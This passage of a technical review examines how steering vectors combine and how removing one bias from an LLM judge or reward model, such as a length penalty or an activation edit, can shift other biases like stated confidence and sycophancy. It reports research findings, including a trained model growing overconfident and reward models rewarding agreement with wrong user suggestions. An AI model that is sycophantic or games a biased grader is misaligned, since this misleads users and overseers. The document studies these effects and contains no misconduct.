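The researchers suggest that the overlap explains why this pair was unreliable, but the overlap appears in later layers than the ones where they injected the vectors. The conciseness measure may also be partly responsible. It counts tokens, and the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others. Suppose an unsteered English answer has 400 tokens and a concise one has 200, a reduction of 50%. If a translation of the concise answer takes 300 tokens, the measured reduction is only 25%. The language vector would then seem to weaken the conciseness vector even if the answer's content were just as brief.

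Adding two vectors at separate layers also makes the angle between them harder to interpret. When the conciseness vector is added at layer 14, several layers have already transformed the change that the language vector made at layer 6. If both are added at one layer, the angle can depend on which layer is chosen. Ghasemi and colleagues found that the same two tones can be nearly perpendicular at one layer and strongly opposed at another. The choice of layer also affects the quality of the text. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sum of the humour and flattery vectors had its strongest effect at layer 16, but the output there was largely gibberish.

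### Vectors that adapt to each other

Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, inject every vector at every layer. Their method keeps each vector's direction fixed but lets a small trained gate set its strength at each token, using the current activation. They tested 126 combinations of a language and a behaviour, such as German and humour, in nine models. The scores below combine success on both attributes with the relevance of the answer, on a scale from 0 to 100:

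| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |
| Second gate trained with the first one fixed | 78.3 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 72.4 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Summed vectors of constant strength | 49.6 |
| ORBIT | 48.2 |

The directions were nearly perpendicular, so being perpendicular is not enough for directions to combine well. The score rose from 49.6 to 82.5 with the same directions when the gates learned to set the strengths together. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports a similar benefit from computing each new vector on activations that the earlier vectors have already shifted.

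These gains don't show how strongly two attributes interact in the model itself, because the gates add their own interaction. Each gate uses the activation to set how strongly it applies its vector, so adding a German vector in an early layer can change how strongly a later gate applies the humour vector, even if the two vectors are perpendicular.

Gurgurov and colleagues also report an interference ratio, the length of the combined push divided by the sum of the separate lengths. In Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio was 0.736 for constant vectors and 0.793 for gates trained together, and they interpret the higher ratio as less cancellation. But two perpendicular pushes of equal length have a ratio of 0.71 without any cancellation, and the ratio rises to 0.79 if one is three times as long. The gates' higher ratio could therefore come from pushes that are less equal in length.

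Their tests of general knowledge come closer to measuring an interaction. Two Llama models answered 70.7% of multiple-choice questions correctly without steering, 62.3% with one constant vector, 41.6% with two and 39.2% with three. One vector lowered accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, so two would lower it by 16.8 if their effects added. They lowered it by 29.1, which is 12.3 points more. The third vector lowered accuracy only slightly more, probably because guessing alone would give about 31%.

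This is the clearest sign of interaction in these experiments, though it concerns damage to the model's general ability and not the steered attributes. The comparison also assumes that the vectors in the pairs do as much damage, on average, as the single vectors. Every pair includes one language vector, but only 9 of the 23 single attributes are languages, so the additive prediction would be too low if language vectors do more damage than the others.

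### Unreliable single vectors

Steering vectors may be unreliable even before they are added together. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model from 2023. On average, steering made the desired answers more likely, but it made them less likely on about a third of the questions, a share that ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour. If two vectors each failed on an independent third of the questions, both would succeed on only 44% of them, even without an interaction.

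Braun and colleagues also used seven types of prompt to extract vectors for the same behaviour. The vectors steered the model about equally well, but the cosine similarity between pairs of them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. The angle between two traits' vectors therefore depends partly on how the vectors were extracted, which is another reason not to treat it as a measure of interaction.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found that steering still varies widely in six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. Across 38 datasets, steering worked better where the average difference between the two groups of activations was large compared with the scatter within each group. This signal-to-noise ratio correlated at 0.76 with how well steering worked.

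The researchers then created artificial activations with many overlapping features whose true directions they knew. The signal-to-noise ratio correlated strongly with how well the extracted vector matched the true direction (rank correlation 0.91), but not with the largest overlap between features (−0.01). A vector may therefore fail because it was poorly estimated, even if its feature barely overlaps with others.

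Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, argues that steering is unreliable when a single direction approximates the behaviour poorly. This could affect judges, since each bias that Xu and colleagues studied seems to have several dimensions. When adding two bias vectors has an unexpected effect, the reason may be that each vector captures only part of its bias.

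### From steering vectors to cues in text

A cue in the text also reaches the grade by a different route from a steering vector. At every layer, attention can bring information from the many padding tokens to the point where the judge produces its score. A vector added at layer 15 skips the earlier layers' processing of the padding. If two cues compete for attention in those earlier layers, adding their vectors later won't reproduce that competition.

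The size of the steering vector also matters, because researchers usually tune it to have a strong effect, whereas a cue changes the activation by whatever amount the text causes. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) addresses this by also steering at natural scale, where the vector is as large as the change in activation between two matched prompts. A vector can also miss much of a cue's effect. For example, the directions that Gupta and colleagues found for misleading cues reversed only a minority of the answers those cues had changed.

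The best evidence that text and vectors can combine additively comes from Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 examples of answers from a persona, such as a narcissist, and also steered it towards that persona. Their model of the result has no interaction between the two:

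log-odds of the persona's answer = constant + a × steering strength + c × Nᵏ

Here N is the number of examples, and k is less than 1, so each further example adds less than the one before. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had an average correlation of 0.98 with the language model's actual probabilities. The probabilities could still change suddenly, because the S-shaped curve is steepest near 50%. Even with such a high correlation, there could be a small interaction. The experiment also combined one vector with text about the same persona, so two vectors, or two different cues, could behave differently.

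*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that explicit personality descriptions in the prompt consistently override steering vectors. A large difference in strength is enough to explain this without an interaction. If an answer starts at even odds, the description adds 6 to its log-odds and the vector subtracts 2, the model still gives that answer 98% of the time.

All these experiments steer models that write text or answer questions. When a model writes text, a small effect from steering has more chances to grow, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next. A judge that produces only a score doesn't have this feedback, so failures in long steered answers may exaggerate how badly two bias vectors would combine in such a judge.

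### Two vectors and two cues in the same judge

The missing experiment would compare summed vectors with combined cues in one judge. Researchers would prepare four versions of every answer: plain, padded, with a fake citation, and with both. At a chosen layer, they would record the activation at the last token before the score. Let h00, h10, h01 and h11 be the activations for the four versions, in that order. On one set of questions, the researchers would calculate three vectors:

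padding vector = average of (h10 − h00)

citation vector = average of (h01 − h00)

joint vector = average of (h11 − h00)

On a second set of questions, researchers would first measure the interaction between the cues from the log-odds or raw scores of each answer's four versions. They would then have the grader score only the plain answers, with the padding vector, the citation vector or both added to its activations, and apply the same formula. The vectors should keep their natural size, since tuning them for the largest effect would change the result.

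| Cues in the text | Summed vectors | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Add | The cues have largely separate effects |
| Interact | Interact by a similar amount | Layers after the injection combine the cues |
| Interact | Add | The interaction arises before the injection, or in a part of the activation that the vectors miss |
| Add | Interact | The vectors differ from the changes that the cues normally cause |

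The joint vector helps explain the third row. Subtracting the padding and citation vectors from it leaves the average of h11 − h10 − h01 + h00, which is the interaction formula applied to the activation. If the remainder is large and adding the joint vector reproduces the grade for answers with both cues, the cues have already interacted by that layer. Repeating the calculation at every layer would show where the interaction begins.

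In *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions*, Zai, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for pairs of personality tendencies, such as logical analysis and exploring possibilities. They extracted a direction for each pair directly, then approximated it with the best weighted sum of the two tendencies' separate directions. For a pair direction of length 1, the part missing from the sum had an average length of 0.38 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.35 in Qwen3-8B and 0.19 in Gemma-3-4B. When the sum used the directions of unrelated tendencies instead, the averages were 0.77, 0.77 and 0.38.

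A remainder of 0.38 means the weighted sum has a cosine of about 0.92 with the joint direction. Some of the remainder may be noise, because each direction came from only ten high-scoring and ten low-scoring role-played characters, and the characters could differ between directions. Zai and colleagues didn't test whether the weighted sum changes the model's behaviour as much as the joint direction does. Using the same questions for all three vectors in the judge experiment would remove this source of noise.

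The experiment would also need a control for rescaling. Researchers could add two random vectors with the same lengths as the padding and citation vectors and the same angle between them. They would then steer along the padding vector with and without a random vector as long as the citation vector. If the random vector weakens the padding effect as much as the citation vector does, the interaction comes from the length of the added vector rather than from anything specific to citations.

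## What happens to the other biases when one is removed

A developer who finds that a grader favours long answers will usually try to remove that bias. The effect on the other biases depends on how the developer uses the grader. If the grader only scores a fixed set of answers, the correction can change only the scores. If the scores also train another model, the correction changes the answers too, because the model learns to write whatever the corrected grader rewards. Another of the grader's biases can then affect the answers more, even though that bias is no stronger than before.

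### Corrections on fixed answers

*Judging the Judges* compares nine debiasing strategies on five judges from 2024 and 2025. The strategies include judging each pair in both orders, asking for step-by-step reasoning, supplying a list of criteria and taking a majority vote. One strategy combines the first three.

The test pairs were meant to be equally good, so an unbiased judge should declare a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the answer with the cue minus the share for the other answer. With a plain prompt, position scored at most 0.04. Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, scored between 0.10 for GPT-4o and 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The length scores came from 50 pairs in which a model had expanded a short answer without adding facts. A positive score is a preference for the longer answer:

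| Judge | Plain prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | Combined strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the formatting bias from 0.76 to 0.60 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 in Claude. But GPT-4o, which had almost no length bias with the plain prompt, showed a clear one with step-by-step reasoning. Eight different verdicts out of only 50 pairs are enough to produce that change, so it needs a larger test. Changing the prompt also affects much more than one bias.

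Such shifts do not show up in overall accuracy. The combined strategy raised Claude's agreement with human verdicts from 58.0% to 69.5%, while Claude's formatting bias rose slightly to 0.73 and its length preference reversed.

Judging in both orders had smaller side effects, changing the formatting score by at most 0.06 and the length score by at most 0.16. We should expect small changes from the arithmetic alone. If the judge decides a pair by position alone, it picks the longer answer in one order and the shorter one in the other, and the two verdicts cancel in a length score averaged over both orders. The swapping strategy records a tie for such a pair, which also contributes zero. The length score should therefore stay the same unless one of the two verdicts was already a tie. So these small side effects don't show that position and length are independent inside the judge. Swapping averages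 out the position bias without changing the judge, which is also why verbosity errors remained after a similar correction in the CaLLM experiments.

The side effects looked larger in an earlier analysis, which counted a preference for the first answer as a preference for the longer one, even though the longer answer came second in 16 of the 50 pairs. A judge that always chose the longer answer would have scored only 34/50 − 16/50 = 0.36, while one that always chose the first answer would have scored 1. One of the paper's summary claims is still that all five judges prefer concise answers, which contradicts the scores based on actual length.

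Swapping the order of the answers can also discard correct verdicts. When the judge was right in one order and wrong in the other, swapping replaced a possibly correct verdict with a tie. On LLMBar, where each pair has one clearly better answer and one that is only superficially appealing, this lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 83.5% to 76.0%.

### Subtracting one bias from a reward

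Developers who train a model against a grader often correct the reward itself. *Reward Bias Substitution* analyses this kind of correction, beginning with a measure of how much a reward depends on each feature of an answer. An evaluator takes a fixed set of answers, called the audit answers, and records features such as length and stated confidence. The evaluator then finds the weighted sum of these features that best approximates the reward. The weights are the reward's linear reliance on the features:

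g = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[ΦR]

Here Φ is the list of features, R is the reward and E is the average over the audit answers. A single-bias mitigation is any change to the reward that makes one of these weights smaller. The simplest version subtracts the feature's contribution:

new reward = old reward − g₁ × length

On the audit answers, the correction sets the weight on length to exactly zero and leaves the other weights unchanged, so checking it on those same answers will always show success.

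Subtracting the length term also leaves interactions in place. If a citation added 1 point to a short answer and 2 points to a long one before the subtraction, it still does afterwards, because the length term cancels out of the interaction formula. The grader may not rely on length on average but still respond more strongly to citations in long answers.

Linear reliance depends on the audit answers as well as on the reward. One of the paper's simulations uses a reward that contains the square of the targeted feature. The feature's measured reliance was 1.00 when the feature averaged 0 in the audit answers and −1.40 when it averaged −1.5. After training, the correction based on the first measurement lowered true quality by 0.10 and the correction based on the second raised it by 0.14, although the original reward and the starting model were the same.

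### Six outcomes after training

Training usually balances a high reward against staying close to the starting model, which researchers call the reference model. KL divergence measures how far the trained model's answers have moved from the reference model's, and a number β, the KL weight, sets the penalty for moving. At the ideal balance, the trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to:

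reference model's probability × e^(reward / β)

To classify a correction, *Reward Bias Substitution* compares a model trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. The classes depend on average true quality and on the average level of every unwanted feature other than the targeted one:

| True quality | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature changes |
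|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

"Changes" covers both increases and decreases, so a correction that weakened a second bias but slightly lowered quality would count as harmful bias substitution, even though nothing was substituted in the ordinary sense. Readers need to know whether the second bias increased or decreased, as well as how the correction was classified.

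Overcorrection can happen because the correction was too strong or because the feature carried useful information. Removing only part of the feature's contribution helps distinguish these causes. If removing half of it improves quality but removing all of it reduces quality, the correction was too strong. If every partial removal reduces quality, scaling the correction down won't help.

### Substitution with a purely additive reward

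Bias substitution does not require the grader's biases to interact. Suppose the reference model's answers vary in length and stated confidence, neither of which should affect the grade. Both features have a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is ρ, and the reward is:

reward = w₁ × length + w₂ × confidence

This reward has no interaction. Multiplying the reference probabilities by e^(reward / β) moves the centre of the normal distribution without changing its shape. With β = 1, the shifts are:

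length shift = w₁ + ρw₂

confidence shift = ρw₁ + w₂

Each feature moves because of its own weight and because it is correlated with the other one. Now set both weights to 1, train a model, and compare it with a model trained after the weight on length has been set to zero:

| Correlation | Original shifts (length, confidence) | Shifts with no weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | (0.5, 0.5) | (−0.5, 1.0) |
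| 0 | (1.0, 1.0) | (0, 1.0) |
| +0.5 | (1.5, 1.5) | (0.5, 1.0) |

When the correlation between length and confidence is −0.5, long answers tend to sound less confident. Rewarding length therefore holds confidence down, and removing that reward doubles the confidence shift from 0.5 to 1. When the correlation is +0.5, rewarding length also raises confidence, so removing that reward reduces the confidence shift from 1.5 to 1. The grader's weight on confidence is 1 throughout, so testing the grader on fixed answers would show no change in that weight.

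Removing a bias from the reward also doesn't return that feature to its original level. The trained model's answers become shorter than the reference model's when the correlation is −0.5, and remain longer when it is +0.5, even though the reward no longer favors length. Returning the average length to the reference level would require a length weight of 0.5 in the first case and −0.5 in the second. The confidence shift would then be 0.75 in both cases.

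A correction can also weaken a second bias simply by shrinking the differences between rewards, because halving every reward has the same effect as doubling β. Some training methods counteract this by rescaling rewards to a standard spread. In the example with a correlation of +0.5, the original reward has a variance of 3 and the corrected one has a variance of 1. Restoring the original spread multiplies the corrected reward by √3, so the confidence shift rises from 1.5 to 1.73 instead of falling to 1. With equal weights and this rescaling, the correction strengthens the second bias at any correlation below 1.

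Interactions in the grader could add to these changes or offset them. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to measure the interaction on fixed answers, as in the factorial designs described earlier, because either cause could change the trained model's answers.

### A length penalty in reinforcement learning

*Reward Bias Substitution* also tests the idea on a real language model. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt. The reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, minus a length penalty:

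reward = reward-model score − λ × number of tokens / 100

They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each value. The results at the two ends of the range were:

| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Ability of confidence to separate right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
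| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

The third measure is the chance that a correct answer comes with higher stated confidence than a wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence does not help tell correct answers from wrong ones. Accuracy on MMLU's multiple-choice questions did not change, and how often the model gave in to a user did not change significantly. Training without a penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at the level of the untrained model. The penalty therefore caused the decline, which the paper classes as harmful bias substitution.

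The explanation for the decline is less certain. The paper suggests that penalising length discourages hedging and that reward models score confident answers higher. This resembles the Gaussian example with a negative correlation. But a shorter answer leaves less room to express doubt or work out a fact, which could raise confidence and lower accuracy even if the reward model did not reward confidence. Repeating the experiment with such a reward model would help to separate these explanations.

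It is also unclear how much length bias there was to remove. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same reward model already penalised verbose answers to school maths problems. On RewardBench 2, a broader set of answers, its scores rose with length (rank correlation 0.27). The experiment's length penalty had a fixed strength rather than one calculated from the model's measured reliance on length, so it may have replaced a small preference for length with a larger preference for brevity. The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can harm other behaviour, but weaker evidence about what happens when a developer removes exactly the bias that was there.

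The link between length and sycophancy mentioned earlier comes from the same paper. The paper analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that still endorsed the poster were shorter, even after controlling for the model and the prompt.

A length penalty could therefore make a model more sycophantic. The training experiment found no such effect, but it measured whether the model changed its answers under pressure from a user, not whether it endorsed a person's conduct. A correlation in ordinary responses can show which other biases to monitor, but it can't show that training will increase them.

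### What scores on fixed answers can't determine

The paper's two theorems concern the evidence needed to classify a correction. The first is that no score computed from the audit answers alone, including accuracy, win rate and linear reliance, can always distinguish successful mitigation, contaminated success, bias substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the evaluator knows the true quality of every audit answer.

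The proof uses one additive reward, one correction and one set of audit answers, but four reference models. Among each reference model's answers, the targeted bias has a different pair of correlations with the second bias and with true quality. With β = 1, the correction has these effects:

| Correlation with second bias | Correlation with quality | Change in second bias | Change in quality | Outcome |
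|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful mitigation |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The proof works for any small positive number in place of 0.1. The audit answers and rewards are identical in all four cases, so every score computed from them is too. In the two cases where the second bias changes, it gets weaker. Replacing the correlation of 0.5 with −0.5 would strengthen it by the same amount without affecting the quality changes, so the theorem also covers substitution in the ordinary sense, where the second bias gets stronger.

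The theorem assumes that training reaches its ideal balance and that the audit answers can come from a source other than the reference model. It proves that audit scores can be misleading, but not that they usually are. If the audit answers come from the reference model and β is known, an evaluator can estimate the outcome without training a model by weighting each answer by e^(reward / β). That estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the reference model rarely writes.

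The second theorem shows that evaluators can always distinguish the four outcomes if they have answers from the models trained before and after the correction, the true quality of those answers, and a list of the unwanted features. It assumes that rewards and features are bounded, that no feature duplicates the others, and that each feature can vary while the rest stay fixed. The proof is short because this information gives evaluators the averages that define the outcomes. In practice, evaluators have only an approximation of true quality, and they can't rule out substitution into a bias that is missing from their list.

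The researchers then surveyed 30 published works on reducing biases in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to show that its correction worked. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the decline appeared only in the researchers' own re-evaluation. Another twelve reported better quality after optimisation but didn't measure the necessary range of other biases. The remaining thirteen didn't measure the change in quality after optimisation. Many of these corrections may still have worked, since missing measurements are not evidence of substitution.

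A correction can nearly remove the targeted bias across all prompts and still leave a bias among answers to the same prompt, which are the answers a reward model has to choose between. The researchers re-tested a correction by Huang and colleagues that fits a smooth curve relating reward to length and subtracts it from the reward. They used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Across five reward models and all prompts in AlpacaEval, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four newer reward models favored shorter answers after the correction, and in three of them this preference was stronger than the original length effect.

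The discrepancy arises because some prompts call for longer answers than others. A correlation across all prompts mixes those differences with how the grader scores answers to the same prompt, and only the scoring within a prompt matters for selection. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the same correction left all five reward models with a positive correlation within prompts. It also lowered the accuracy of one model's selected answers by 3.6 percentage points.

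### Linear edits of reward models

A developer can also edit the reward model's activations. For each cue, Fein and colleagues found a direction in the final layer from the difference between average activations with and without the cue. They then removed each activation's component along that direction before the model calculated the reward.

Removing a direction, unlike subtracting a length term, can change how the grader responds to other cues, even if the final calculation is linear. Suppose the reward is the sum of an activation's two numbers, and the padding direction is (1, 0). A citation moves the activation by (−0.6, 0.8), which raises the reward by 0.2. Removing the padding direction leaves only the second number, so the same citation then raises the reward by 0.8. If the citation instead moved the activation by (0.6, 0.8), its effect would fall from 1.4 to 0.8. The citation bias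 changes size in both cases, even though padding and citations never interact.

The edits reduced several biases in the five reward models that the team tested. For length, they used an incorrect answer to each maths problem, a correct answer of similar length, and a verbose version of the correct answer that was more than twice as long. The table shows how often each model preferred the correct answer to the incorrect one:

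| Reward model | Concise, before edit | Verbose, before edit | Concise, after edit | Verbose, after edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, favoured verbose answers. The other four penalised them, probably because their developers had tried to remove a preference for length from the training data. The edit narrowed the gap in every model, regardless of the direction of the bias. But without its length bias, DeBERTa still judged maths poorly, doing slightly worse than guessing on both kinds of answer.

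The edit also worked in best-of-N selection. On AlpacaEval, it reduced the average size of the within-prompt correlation between reward and length from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-controlled win rate rose for four of the five models. These results rule out overcorrection in those four cases, to the extent that the win rate measures true quality. To tell successful mitigation from contaminated success, the researchers would also have to report the confidence and sycophancy of the selected answers.

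The bias against uncertainty was the easiest to remove. Before the edit, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure". After the edit, the effect of that opening ranged from a 1.8-point fall to a 3.6-point gain. The models still usually preferred the direct version of an answer when they had ranked the options correctly, so the edit did not simply make them favor hedging.

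Position bias can affect even a reward model that reads one answer at a time, because its score can depend on where the correct option appears in a list within the question. The edit reduced this bias substantially in DeBERTa but barely changed it in Skywork-Llama-8B on multiple-choice questions.

Sycophancy was much harder to separate from useful behaviour. The table shows how often two of the models agreed with a user's suggestion. The wrong suggestions were for questions that the model could otherwise answer, and the correct ones were for questions that it would otherwise get wrong:

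| Model and test | Wrong suggestion, before | Wrong suggestion, after | Correct suggestion, before | Correct suggestion, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, MMLU | 50.0% | 36.2% | 82.6% | 37.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 75.6% | 88.7% | 96.3% | 27.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B, BIG-bench | 36.5% | 16.0% | 57.0% | 16.8% |

In two of these tests, the edit reduced harmful agreement but reduced helpful agreement far more. In the other, harmful agreement increased as well. A direction for agreement with the user doesn't contain information about whether a suggestion is good. Barzdukas and colleagues found the same problem with self-preference when steering reversed justified choices along with unjustified ones.

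Fein and colleagues also found that rewards depend slightly on how closely an answer resembles the writing of particular language models. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in magnitude but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. The researchers argue that a single linear edit can't remove this bias, because style is mixed with content and its effect varies with the prompt.

Combining the edits for length, position, uncertainty and stated confidence lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%. As with Claude's combined strategy, stable accuracy doesn't show that the untargeted biases stayed the same, because an edit that strengthens one bias and weakens another may hardly change the number of correct verdicts.

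A more selective edit may help when useful information overlaps with a bias. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They compared 500 pairs of answers with the same content, one formatted in Markdown and one not, and looked for features that were consistently stronger in the formatted version. Most of the leading candidates were in layers 1 to 3. The researchers then set the ten best-scoring features to zero whenever the reward model read an answer.

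This edit raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 percentage points across six reward models based on Llama 3.1 8B, on the hardest part of RM-Bench, where wrong answers are better formatted than correct ones. Sun and colleagues report that suppressing the activation differences directly seriously damaged performance, because formatting shares those activations with other information. So a bias that one kind of edit can't remove without harming performance may still be separable from useful judgement.

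The autoencoder doesn't reproduce activations perfectly, so using it changes the reward even when no feature is removed. The change was about 0.65 to 1.14 points in the ten layers that the researchers considered for editing. A test for side effects should therefore compare three versions of the reward model: the original, one that uses the autoencoder without removing anything, and one with the formatting features removed. Measuring the effects of padding and citations in all three, separately and together, would show whether removing the formatting bias had changed the other biases or their interaction.
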